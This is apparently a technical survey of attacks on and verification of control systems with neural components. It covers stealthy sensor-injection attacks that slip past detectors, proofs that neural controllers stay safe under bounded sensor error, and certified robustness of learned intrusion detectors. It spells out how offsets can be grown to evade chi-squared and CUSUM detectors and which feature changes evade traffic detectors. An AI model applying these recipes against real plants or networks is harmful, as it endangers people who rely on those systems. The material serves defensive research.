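A plant with one state variable shows why this works. Without control, it multiplies any deviation by 1.2 at each step. The controller reduces this factor to 0.5:

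x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − 0.7 y(k) + w(k)

Suppose the sensor noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the offset starts at 0.01 and grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. The fake state x − s then follows the same equation as the state of a healthy plant. It differs from a normal run only by the initial 0.01, which the controller halves at every step. The total KL divergence therefore stays below about 0.0001, so no detector has an advantage of more than about 1 percentage point. After 40 steps the offset is 14.7, and the real plant is far from where it should be.

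The controller controls the fake state but does not correct the offset. A plant that diverges faster becomes unsafe sooner, which gives the detector less time. In nonlinear systems, when the controller converges faster, the attack's trace also fades faster, which is why Khazraei and colleagues find that better control can make a system more vulnerable. For linear plants with linear controllers, stealthy attacks exist regardless of the controller.

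Their main theorem for nonlinear plants has four conditions:

- Without an attack, the controller returns the plant to its operating point exponentially fast.
- Without control, the plant can move arbitrarily far away, even under certain bounded disturbances.
- The plant and the controller are close enough to linear near the operating point.
- The attacker's running estimate of the state is accurate enough.

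The third condition is the inequality L₁ + L₃‖B‖ < c₃/c₄. L₁ and L₃ measure how nonlinear the plant and the controller are, and c₃ is larger when the controlled plant converges faster. If the attacker knows the state exactly and the conditions hold, ε can be arbitrarily close to zero. Without an estimate of the state, the attacker can calculate the offset in advance from the plant's equations, but the conditions then become stricter as the intended damage grows. If the plant is linear, the attacker needs no estimate.

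The attacker still needs extensive knowledge and access. Khazraei and colleagues assume full knowledge of the system, although the attack does not use the noise distribution or the perception network. The attacker must also replace the camera images with convincing images of the fake state, and may have to falsify other sensors' readings to match. In the researchers' view, the attacker has to compromise the camera's software or its connection to the controller; a sticker on a road sign would not be enough.

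### The pendulum and the car

Khazraei and colleagues simulated two systems whose controllers they had trained by reinforcement learning. The first keeps a pendulum upright using images and an angular velocity sensor. A second network, trained on 500 images, estimates the angle for a chi-squared detector. Starting from an offset of 0.001 in both angle and angular velocity, the attacks drove the pendulum into the unsafe region. The residual stayed at its normal level when the attacker's estimate of the state was off by up to 0.05, and also under the attack that used no estimate. Larger estimation errors made the attack easier to detect.

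The second system keeps a car in its lane at 25 metres per second. The attacker shifts the images sideways and falsifies the heading, starting with an error of 0.001 radians, a tenth of the heading sensor's standard error. At that speed, the offset grows by 2.5 cm per second, or 75 cm in half a minute. The car drifted left or right, depending on the sign of the offset. In 1,000 simulated attacks, a chi-squared detector and a CUSUM detector, which keeps a running total of evidence, raised alarms no more often than their normal rate of 5%.

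The printed constants do not show that these systems meet the theorem's conditions. For the pendulum, L₁ is at least 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.066, but the limit is 0.057. For the car, the paper gives a product as 0.0106, but it works out to about 0.03, very close to the limit of 0.032. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the attacks may still be just as stealthy. But the evidence for these two systems comes from simulations that tested only standard detectors, so it does not prove that the attacks evade every detector.

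A system that does not meet the conditions may still be vulnerable. Khazraei and colleagues suggest that a plant that is stable without control can be protected from such attacks, but they leave the analysis to later work. A plant on the borderline between stable and unstable, such as the water tank, is not protected. Suppose the tank's disturbances are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25 cm, and an attacker lowers the readings by 10 cm in total over 100,000 steps, so that each step looks like a tiny extra leak. The KL divergence between the readings with and without the attack is at most 0.008, so the best detector beats random guessing by less than 9 percentage points, and the tank can overflow.

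### What more training cannot provide

The limit also applies to a learned detector, because its output is a function of the data it receives. Training can bring its performance closer to the best possible for those data, but if the best possible advantage is 1 percentage point, a larger network or more examples of attacks cannot raise it to 2. No proof about such a detector, including the kind discussed later for particular trained networks, can guarantee that it would detect this attack.

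Detectors are still useful against less capable attackers. An attacker who knows the plant only roughly, or who leaves one sensor untouched, leaves larger traces that a good detector can find. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) argues that few residual-based detectors account for attackers trying to stay hidden, and designs one that does, using the KL divergence.

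To get beyond the limit, the defender has to change what the detector receives. In the example with the factor 1.2, suppose the defender has a second, equally noisy sensor that the attacker cannot tamper with. It measures x while the first reports x − s, so their difference reveals the offset s. By step 35 the offset is almost 6, more than four times the normal spread of that difference, and an alarm is very likely. The attacker can still move the plant by a few standard deviations of the noise before then, so the trusted sensor protects the plant only if the plant has at least that much margin and responds in time.

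Protecting every sensor is often too expensive. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) studies how much an attacker who can reach only a few sensors can disturb a process at a given risk of detection. It also derives a metric for how vulnerable each measurement is, which can help a designer decide which sensors to protect first.

Physical limits work without detecting an attack. An overflow pipe large enough for the tank's full inflow responds to the true water level, regardless of the sensor reading. The weaker heater in the smart-home example cannot open the window on its own, even if an attacker controls every reading and command.

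## Proving that a neural network controller stays safe under sensor attack

Detectors and redundant sensors can limit how wrong a controller's readings are, but some error always remains. The controller has to keep the plant safe for every error up to that limit. Proving this for the water tank takes a little arithmetic, because its controller is one rule with one threshold. A neural network has thousands of weights and no explicit rule to check, so the proof needs a program that bounds the network's output for all the readings it might receive, and an argument that connects those bounds to the motion of the plant.

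### Intervals, straight lines and splits

Many networks alternate between weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function, most often relu(z) = max(0, z). The absolute-value network from the first section, shifted by 10, computes how far a temperature reading s is from 10 degrees:

h = relu(s − 10) + relu(10 − s)

For s in [9, 11], interval bounds again give [0, 2], and a split at s = 10 gives the true range, [0, 1]. The interval bounds are wider because they allow both terms to be large at once, which can't happen.

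Linear bound propagation keeps track of such connections. It encloses each relu between two straight lines instead of two numbers. If the input z of a relu can be anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both relus, so the upper lines are (s − 9)/2 and (11 − s)/2. They add up to exactly 1, because s cancels. With the same α for both relus, the lower lines cancel too and give 0. One pass therefore proves that h lies in [0, 1] without any split. The choice of α matters, though. With 1 for the first relu and 0 for the second, the lower bound is s − 10, which falls to −1 at s = 9.

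In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a linear function of the inputs alone. Over a box of inputs, that function has its smallest and largest values at corners of the box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass takes about as long as calculating a gradient, the routine operation in training.

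Straight lines can still be too loose. Suppose that a controller opens a valve in proportion to the temperature above 10 degrees, but never more than halfway:

c = relu(s − 10) − relu(s − 10.5)

For s in [9, 11], the output never exceeds 0.5, but the best upper bound from the lines is 0.75. Splitting the interval at s = 10 lowers the bound to 0.5, because the output is 0 below 10 and the first relu equals s − 10 above 10.

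The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. "Alpha" refers to the slopes α, which it optimises, and "beta" to its method for including split ReLUs in the linear bounds. It first follows gradients to search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a single pass of linear bounds before it starts to split. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once.

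### The scale of current verifiers

In the 2026 verification competition, 13 tools attempted 3,618 problems on 553 networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. A deliberately simple tool that never splits problems into smaller ones came ninth. The competition has grown since 2025, when it had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), compared with 30 benchmarks in 2026.

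The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The networks for control tasks were much smaller. An aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark used networks with 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and a benchmark on controller stability used a network with 275 parameters. But parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because a controller's proof has to cover every state the plant may enter, while image benchmarks typically cover only small changes to one picture.

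Stability proofs show how much work this can take. A Lyapunov function V resembles an energy: it is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If such a function exists, the plant settles at the target. For a plant f with a controller π, the condition is

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x)

for every state x in the region except the target. A verifier can treat the whole expression as one large network and bound it. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) checked conditions of this kind for a quadrotor drone. The proof took 1.1 billion subproblems and about 22 hours. For a larger region of states, it took nearly 1.5 billion and 29 hours. Without their method, alpha-beta-CROWN finished neither proof within three days.

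The method uses information that earlier verifiers discarded. When a linear bound fails to prove the property on a whole box of inputs, it often still proves it on part of the box. The verifier can remove that part and continue with the rest. It can also use the same linear bound to tighten the bounds inside the network. On a stability benchmark from the 2024 competition, this reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The running time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each remaining subproblem took longer.

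A Lyapunov proof can also cover a bounded sensor attack by treating the sensor error e as an extra input. The proof must then show that V(f(x, π(x + e))) ≤ ρ for every x with V(x) ≤ ρ and every e of size at most ε. This makes the set of states with V(x) ≤ ρ invariant, so the attacker cannot push the plant out of it. Requiring V to fall at every step would be too strict, since even a small false reading can move a plant that is already at its target. Each attacked sensor adds an input to the verification problem, and the number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of inputs.

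### Following the whole loop for a limited time

Closed-loop reachability analysis can prove safety without a Lyapunov function. A reachability tool starts with a set of possible states and bounds the network's output over that set. It then calculates every state the plant could be in after one control period and uses the result as the starting set for the next. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe over the periods analyzed.

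Errors in the calculation can build up from step to step. Suppose a controller corrects half of any deviation x, so the next deviation is x − 0.5x. If the deviation starts in [−1, 1], it shrinks to at most about 0.001 after ten steps. A tool that bounds x and 0.5x separately gets [−1.5, 1.5] after one step and about [−58, 58] after ten. Practical tools avoid most of this growth by tracking how the command depends on the state, but they still have to simplify their sets as they go.

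*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison that shows the state of the art. Four tools were run on 12 benchmarks, including a cruise controller, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. The time limits in the specifications ranged from 0.4 to 40 seconds. One tool, CORA, proved 14 of its 23 problem instances and refuted seven, each with a rigorously checked violating run. One of the 14 proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covered a smaller set of starting states than the benchmark specified.

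CORA left two instances undecided, including the spacecraft, whose controller has 512 hidden neurons. Simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated sets grew too large to be useful.

How a controller was trained can affect the time needed to prove it safe more than its size does. A navigation benchmark includes two controllers with the same architecture. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states, which was meant to make its output less sensitive to small changes in the state. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the first safe and 2.3 seconds to prove the second safe. False readings from a bounded attack also change the controller's input by small amounts, so such training should help there too, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

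The controllers in these benchmarks receive the plant's true state. To cover a sensor attack of up to ε, a tool would enlarge the set of network inputs by ε in every direction before each pass through the network. The rest of the method would stay the same, but the sets would grow faster.

### The worst error at every moment

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) includes sensor error in its analysis. The controller receives x + e instead of the true state x, where e can be any error within a given bound. The analysis works backwards from the final time T to find every starting state from which some sequence of these errors leads to a failure.

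Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest unsafe state, with a negative sign if x is itself unsafe. Let m(x, t) be the smallest distance that the plant reaches between t and T if errors e and disturbances d are as harmful as possible. At the end, m(x, T) = l(x). For a short time step Δ before that,

m(x, t) ≈ min( l(x), min over e and d of m(x + f(x, π(x + e), d) Δ, t + Δ) )

where f gives the plant's rate of change. As Δ shrinks to zero, this becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. A start is safe if m is positive there. The calculation chooses e afresh at every moment with full knowledge of the state, so the result covers any attacker who stays within the bound, however well informed.

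Lin and colleagues applied this to a rover that avoids obstacles in the dark. Its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights, which uses energy. They used alpha-beta-CROWN to find the range of commands that these errors could cause the neural controller to give at each of 100 million grid points. This took about half an hour, and solving the equation took another 20 seconds. They then calculated how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state and used the result to decide when it should switch on its headlights.

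They also compared the method with random testing of the controller that the network had learned to imitate. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each state on the grid, and these runs missed many of the unsafe starting states they had found with the equation.

In a simpler test with one obstacle, NNV 2.0, a widely used set-propagation tool, marked as unsafe a region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large. The ratio grew with the length of the period, which is consistent with errors accumulating.

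The main drawback is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per dimension, three variables need a million grid points, and the quadrotor's twelve would need 10²⁴. The solver also only approximates the equation between grid points, so its results are less rigorous than a machine-checked proof. Like the tools in the annual comparison, it covers a limited time, which is five seconds for the rover.

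### A specification between the network and the plant

A proof for all time usually needs an invariant. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, get one by dividing the work. They look for a specification ψ of the network alone that is strong enough to make the whole system safe. The proof then has two parts:

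1. the trained network N satisfies ψ;
2. for every function f, if f satisfies ψ, then the plant with f as its controller is always safe.

A neural network verifier proves the first part. The second part doesn't involve the network's weights, so a person can prove it in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. If the developers retrain the network, they only need to repeat the first part.

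Teuber and colleagues had already combined a network verifier with KeYmaera X in this way, but they joined the two results by hand. Daggitt and colleagues use the Vehicle language, in which the developer writes ψ once. Vehicle translates it into a training objective, queries for the Marabou verifier, and a statement for a theorem prover (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra). For Agda and Rocq, it also stores a fingerprint of the verified network file, which guards against someone later swapping in a different network.

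The theorem prover represents the network as a function with unknown contents, and ψ is an assumption about that function. The final result therefore depends on Marabou and Vehicle being correct, and on the deployed program computing the same function that Marabou analysed. Floating-point arithmetic can make the two functions differ. Daggitt and colleagues consider it impractical to put the whole network into the theorem prover, because earlier attempts scaled poorly. They expect verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a theorem prover can check.

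### A car in a crosswind

Their running example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind, a classic verification problem to which they add a neural controller. Let p be the car's sideways distance from the middle of the road, v its sideways velocity from steering, w the wind speed and s the position reading. At each step:

w(k+1) = w(k) + g(k+1)

p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k) + w(k+1)

s(k+1) = p(k+1) + e(k+1)

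v(k+1) = v(k) + N(s(k+1), s(k))

The wind can change by at most 1 per step, so |g| ≤ 1, and the sensor error e is at most ε = 0.25. The network N receives the current reading s′ and the previous reading s. Its specification is

|N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. The network therefore has to stay close to the simple rule N = s − 2s′.

To see why this rule works, write out the position two steps ahead:

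p(k+2) = p(k+1) + v(k+1) + w(k+2) = p(k+1) + v(k) + w(k+1) + N + g(k+2)

By the second equation, v(k) + w(k+1) is just p(k+1) − p(k), the distance that the car moved in the last step. So

p(k+2) = 2p(k+1) − p(k) + N + g(k+2)

Now let r = N + 2s(k+1) − s(k), which the specification limits to less than 1.25 in size. Replacing each reading by the position plus its error makes the old positions cancel:

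p(k+2) = r + g(k+2) − 2e(k+1) + e(k)

The distance from the middle is therefore always less than 1.25 + 1 + 3ε, which equals 3 when ε = 0.25. The road extends 3 units to either side of the middle, which matches the limit of 3.25 on the readings (3 plus the sensor error).

The proof is by induction. If the last two positions were on the road, both readings were within 3.25 of the middle, so the specification applies and the next position is on the road too. A car that starts at rest in the middle, in still air, is at most 1 unit from the middle after the first step, which gives the base case. The wind speed can grow by 1 at every step forever without pushing the car off the road, because the controller estimates the total drift from two readings and steers against it.

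The example also shows why verifiers need linear bounds. Even for a network that follows the rule exactly, interval bounds put both N and 2s′ − s between −9.75 and 9.75, and their sum between −19.5 and 19.5, although the true sum is always 0. Linear bounds keep s and s′ as variables, so most of the sum cancels before the verifier calculates a number.

### Letting the attacker use part of the error

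Daggitt and colleagues do not model an attacker. Their proof uses only the size of the error e, not its cause, so e can represent noise plus a bounded attack. This extension is not in their paper, but it needs no new mathematics.

Suppose that the network may deviate from the rule by up to δ instead of 1.25. The car stays within 1 + 3ε + δ of the middle, so it stays on the road if

δ ≤ 2 − 3ε

with the specification now covering readings up to 3 + ε. If noise alone accounts for 0.25, the trade-off is:

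| Total error ε | Part left for the attacker | Deviation allowed to the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.67 | 0.42 | 0 |

At ε = 2/3, the network would have to follow the rule exactly. Below that value, a designer can increase resistance to attack by training a more accurate network and proving that it meets the stricter specification. A bounded attack on the steering command reduces the network's allowed deviation by the size of the bound.

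The formula also shows which attack is worst. If the attacker shifts every reading by the same amount ε, the two error terms partly cancel and the attack moves the car by only ε. If the attacker first overstates the position by ε and then understates it by ε, the attack moves the car by 3ε. With a gust in the same direction, a car that exactly follows the rule reaches 1 + 3ε, so it can leave the road for any ε above 2/3. A test that used only constant shifts would underestimate how far an attack can move the car by a factor of three.

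An attacker who can send any reading breaks the proof, because a reading such as 500 lies outside the region that the verifier checked. Taking the median of three position sensors restores the proof. If at most one sensor is captured at a time, the median stays within the honest sensors' error of 0.25, so ε is 0.25 again and the original specification and proof apply unchanged. Unlike the redundancy theorem, this argument applies to each step separately, so it holds even if the attacker captures a different sensor at each step.

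### A device that doses an antibiotic

The car moves in discrete steps, but Daggitt and colleagues also proved, in Rocq, that a medical device with continuous dynamics is safe for all time. The device gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a limit C_safe.

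After a single dose D, a standard model gives the concentration at time t as

C(D, t) = D k_a / (V_d (k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e t) − e^(−k_a t))

where k_a and k_e are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V_d is the volume of blood. The concentration rises to a peak at

t* = ln(k_a / k_e) / (k_a − k_e)

and then falls. The specification for the network says that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose must not exceed C_safe:

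c + C(N(x), t*) ≤ C_safe

The proof is by induction on the number of doses. Doses are at least t* apart, so by the time of a new dose, every earlier one has passed its peak. From then on, the earlier doses contribute at most c, the concentration when the new dose is given, and the new dose contributes at most its own peak. The specification requires c plus that peak to be within the limit, so the total concentration stays within it too.

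The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines. Much of the effort went into calculus that network verifiers can't do. For example, t* may be irrational, so Vehicle gives Marabou rational bounds for the exponentials, and Rocq proves that the true values lie between them. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The team trained it with the specification as an objective, and Marabou confirmed that it meets the specification. The team believes this is the first proof of its kind in a general-purpose theorem prover.

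The guarantee only rules out overdoses. A network that always chose a dose of zero would satisfy it without treating anyone.

Daggitt and colleagues assume that the device receives the exact concentration, but the specification holds for every temperature, cell count, age and weight in the stated ranges. An attacker who forges any of these four within its range can therefore make the treatment worse but can't cause an overdose.

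If an attacker lowers the concentration reading by up to a, the network may choose a dose that takes the true concentration as high as C_safe + a. The excess doesn't build up, because each dose is based on a new reading and the same bound applies each time. As long as the device keeps readings within the verified range, lowering the limit in the specification by a restores the original guarantee.

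### Why cameras are harder

A single inequality can describe every reading that the controller might receive from a position sensor, by requiring the reading to be within ε of the true position. A specification for a camera would have to cover every image that could show the car at that position, in any light and weather and with any dirt on the lens, and no formula on pixel values describes this set. A verifier can check all small pixel changes around one image, but this covers only a tiny part of what the camera might record.

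Proofs for camera-driven systems therefore usually replace the camera and the perception network with an estimate x + e and assume a bound on e. Lin and colleagues took this approach for an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from images taken by a wing-mounted camera, and a simple formula converts these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds.

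To find a bound, they ran the perception network on test images from a flight simulator and recorded its errors. They calculated bounds that contained a given share of these errors, and analysed the system under each bound. The aircraft was safe from its starting position under bounds covering up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe, but they found other settings of the same formula that were safe.

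These percentages are the share of test images with errors inside each bound, not the probability that a run is safe. About one test image in 300 had an error beyond the 99.68% bound, and the proof doesn't apply to a run that contains such an image. If these errors occurred independently, about 6% of 20-image runs would contain at least one. One large error doesn't necessarily push an aircraft off the runway, and the analysis assumes the worst error at every moment, which is unlikely by chance. But the result is sensitive to rare cases, since changing the bound's coverage by two images in ten thousand changed the verdict for the original controller.

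The percentages mean even less under attack, because they describe simulator images that nobody had tampered with, and an attacker can look for images that cause unusually large errors. Sasaki and colleagues note in their introduction that a change people can hardly see may be enough to make a well-trained network misclassify an image.

Better evidence for the bound is sometimes available. For a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign, Santa Cruz and colleagues proved a bound from the geometry of the camera. Another option is to train a second network to generate images from the state. The combined system then has only a few inputs, which makes it possible to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that includes such a generator, which uses five input numbers to produce images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. A proof based on a generator applies to a real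 camera only if the generator can produce every image the camera might record.

Even a perfect bound on the perception network's error doesn't help if the attacker replaces the whole image, as in the attacks of Khazraei and colleagues. The network then accurately estimates the position shown in the false image, so its estimate is wrong by however much the attacker chooses. To the controller, this is the same as a captured position sensor that can report any value. Taking the median still works if the car has two other position sensors that don't depend on the camera. The ε in the proof then has to be the largest error of any uncompromised sensor, so one imprecise sensor can use up most of the allowance that covers both the network's error and the attack.

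## What has been proved about learned intrusion detectors

The proofs about neural controllers assume a limit on the error in a sensor reading, often because a detector would catch any larger error. If the detector is itself a neural network, someone still has to show that it will raise an alarm in time.

Learned traffic detectors take features of network connections as input, such as packet sizes, the gaps between packets and protocol flags, while learned process detectors take the plant's sensor readings and actuator states. All the proofs below are about traffic detectors. The evidence on process detectors consists of attacks and tests.

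### Why a small ball suits images better than traffic

Robustness proofs for image classifiers usually concern a local property:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: N(x′) = N(x)

Here N is the network, x is a particular image, and the points x′ form a small ball around x. Such a ball makes sense for images because changing every pixel slightly gives another possible image of the same thing.

In network traffic, attacks with the same purpose can have very different features, as Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*. If an attacker floods a web server with requests over a slower connection, or requests a larger page, the packet sizes and the gaps between packets change, and no small ball around the first version's features contains the second's.

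A ball also contains many points that no traffic could produce. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, perturbed recorded attacks and checked whether their features were still consistent, for example whether bytes per second still equalled total bytes divided by duration. Depending on the method, 74% to 93% of the perturbed records failed. A certificate for a ball holds even if most of its points are impossible, but a verifier may fail to issue one because of a counterexample that nobody could send.

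Researchers usually report local robustness as the share of test inputs that have the property. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) object that this share means little when attackers can choose inputs unlike the test data. They train classifiers to satisfy global properties, which hold for every input. One such property is monotonicity. For example, in a detector of websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, more background threads must never make a site look less suspicious. Their detector of Twitter spam accounts satisfies five global properties, but its detection rate is 5.4% lower and it raises 0.1% more false alarms. These classifiers are sets of logical rules with learned numbers, which are easier to verify than neural networks.

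### Specifications for whole regions of traffic

Flood and colleagues apply the global approach to a neural traffic detector. Its input is a flow, meaning the packets of one connection, described by the size, timing, flags and direction of the first few packets. Two more features give the protocol and the time since the same two machines last connected. The simplest specification concerns port scans by the tool nmap, which are short and predictable:

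for every flow x: if elapsed(x) ≤ β and αᵢ ≤ sizeᵢ(x) ≤ βᵢ for i = 1, 2, 3, then N(x) = malicious

An expert chooses bounds for some features. The others can take any valid value, so the rule covers a huge number of flows that nobody has recorded. The expert doesn't have to define the attack completely, because the network learns from data how to treat flows the rule doesn't cover.

The rules for attacks on web servers combine more conditions. If a flow opens with a proper handshake and a normal web request, has ordinary gaps and sizes, and doesn't follow the previous connection too quickly, the network must classify it as benign. If the handshake is proper but the gaps are abnormal, it must classify the flow as malicious. (As printed, the rule for rapid floods of requests also ends in "benign", presumably a misprint.)

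The team wrote the rules in the Vehicle language and checked them with the Marabou verifier, the same tools that Daggitt and colleagues used for controllers. The first version of a rule usually failed verification. For example, if a rule for benign traffic left the duration unbounded, the verifier would return a flow with a negative duration that the network classified as malicious. A person looked at each counterexample and, if no real traffic could match it, rewrote the rule to exclude it. Some rules needed more than 40 rounds. Each rewrite reduces the traffic that the guarantee covers, so if a person wrongly dismisses a counterexample, the guarantee no longer covers some real traffic.

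When a detector genuinely violates a rule, the team uses a gradient search to find flows inside the rule's region that get the wrong label, then retrains the detector with those flows correctly labeled. The port-scan detector needed this step because, without it, the verifier could not prove any of the properties, even with narrower bounds.

The number of cases was another obstacle, because each of the first ten packets can travel in either direction and a property that must hold for every combination needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 checks. Flood and colleagues reduced this to 16 by keeping only four common patterns, which account for about 60% of the malicious training data. Verifying all the global specifications for a network with about 44,000 parameters then took roughly eight minutes. One specification also held for larger networks trained on the same regions, but proving it took 41 seconds for the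 smallest and five and a half hours for one with 2.8 million parameters.

### How much of the traffic the proofs cover

The full set of rules for denial-of-service attacks covers every malicious flow in the test data, but one of those rules labels any flow without a well-formed web opening as malicious. Taken literally, that rule would include an ordinary name lookup, so it suits only a detector that receives nothing but web traffic. The denial-of-service rules that Flood and colleagues verified cover 83% of the malicious test flows, and the proof alone guarantees that those flows are detected. For password-guessing attacks on SSH, a remote login protocol, the figure is 57%. The proofs offer much less protection against false alarms, since the rule for benign web traffic covers only 2.2% of the benign test flows.

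The more surprising result concerns data from other networks. The team trained on one public dataset and tested on a later one and on traffic they generated themselves. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught:

| Detector of denial-of-service attacks | Later dataset | Generated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| LUCID, a published detector | 0.54 | 0.55 |
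| Same small network, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Small network, trained on the specifications | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Flood and colleagues call this a 40% improvement over LUCID. The gains over LUCID are 37 and 41 percentage points, and the gains over the team's own network with ordinary training are nearly as large. The baselines are weak, though. Half of the test flows were malicious, so a detector that raised an alarm for every flow would have an F1 score of 0.67.

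Local robustness did not have the same effect. The team trained another copy of the network to be robust in a ball around each training point and verified that it was robust there, but it scored 0.58 on the test data.

They also used the verifier to look for weaknesses in an ordinary detector of database attacks. They allowed the attacker only to increase features of its own packets, then enlarged the bounds until counterexamples appeared. Delaying packets was by far the most effective way to evade the detector, padding them required much larger changes, and altering flags alone never worked. The ranking applies only to that network, but a designer can use it to see which features the network relies on too heavily.

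### A solver-checked ensemble and certified smoothing

*PROTECTION* (Ibadulla and Asad, 2026), presented at a workshop in 2025, builds a detector for IoT networks from several classifiers. A logic solver checks each classifier around each training sample. Small changes to the sample must leave the output probability outside a "thick" decision boundary, a band around the point where the verdict flips. With a band from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, a probability of 0.55 would fail even if the verdict were right. If a classifier fails on a sample, the method passes that sample to another classifier, and it trains more classifiers until every sample passes. This guarantee is stronger than a test result, but it covers only the training samples and small changes to them.

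Certified smoothing gives a weaker kind of guarantee that works for much larger models. The detector classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the majority verdict. If a share p of all noisy copies would get that verdict, no change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the underlying network, and it is statistical because the program has to estimate p from a sample.

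*BARS Local Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Based Traffic Analysis Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted smoothing to traffic by adjusting the noise to features of very different kinds. When Flood and colleagues applied BARS to one of the globally verified networks, it certified radii well above 1, although every feature runs from 0 to 1. Clipping had removed most of the noise because it pushed features below 0, so these radii give no useful information. A successor, *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers padding, delays and inserted dummy packets together. A ball around the original features represents insertion badly because an inserted packet shifts all the later ones.

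*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) adds noise only to features that the attacker controls directly, such as the sizes of the packets it sends. The detectors are language models with 8 billion parameters, which is far too large for exact verifiers. Each certificate uses 200 noisy copies of the input and has a confidence of 99.9%. Even if all 200 copies receive the same label, p is only guaranteed to be at least 0.966, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius cannot exceed 0.25 × 1.826 ≈ 0.46.

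The certified radius must be at least 0.05 × √14 ≈ 0.19 to cover an attacker who can change each of 14 features by 0.05. The two models classified 69% and 55% of samples correctly with at least that radius on one dataset, 65% and 100% on another, and only 3% and 4% on a dataset of IoT traffic. Even at a radius of 0.05, certified accuracy on the IoT dataset was at most 10%. Li raised it to 76% and 69% by doubling the number of noisy copies in the training data.

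Adding noise to randomly chosen features performed, on average, within 2 percentage points of adding it to the features the method selects. Training the model on the same kind of noise that the certificate uses mattered more than the choice of features.

### Robust to known attacks, blind to new ones

Zaro tested whether detectors that are robust to perturbed attacks also catch new ones, as people sometimes assume. Zaro measured both abilities on the same four detectors, with alarm thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1% of benign flows. In one experiment, an attacker could perturb 42 features of known attacks, by up to about a factor of two for a typical feature. In the other, Zaro removed a whole family of attacks from the training data and tested each detector on that family.

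| Detector | Known attacks, perturbed | Unseen families (average) | Unseen denial of service | Unseen port scans | Unseen password guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 98.8% | 48.1% | 57.3% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 3.8% | 6.9% | 2.3% |

The first two detectors are ensembles of decision trees, and for these Zaro also used an exact solver to search for any evasion within the attacker's limits. The solver certified detection of at least 99.8% of the tested flows for the random forest and 100.0% for XGBoost. Weak attacks in the first experiment therefore can't explain the low scores on unseen families. XGBoost missed most of the flows from those families despite its almost perfect certificate.

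The certificate covers inputs near known attacks, and a new family may lie outside that region. Retraining on a different sample can also change the result. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two of five runs and about a quarter in the other three. Detectors trained only on benign traffic did no better, catching 10.5% and 4.6% of flows from unseen families on average. On a second dataset, the tree ensembles improved to 83% and 71%, but the convolutional network stayed at 29%.

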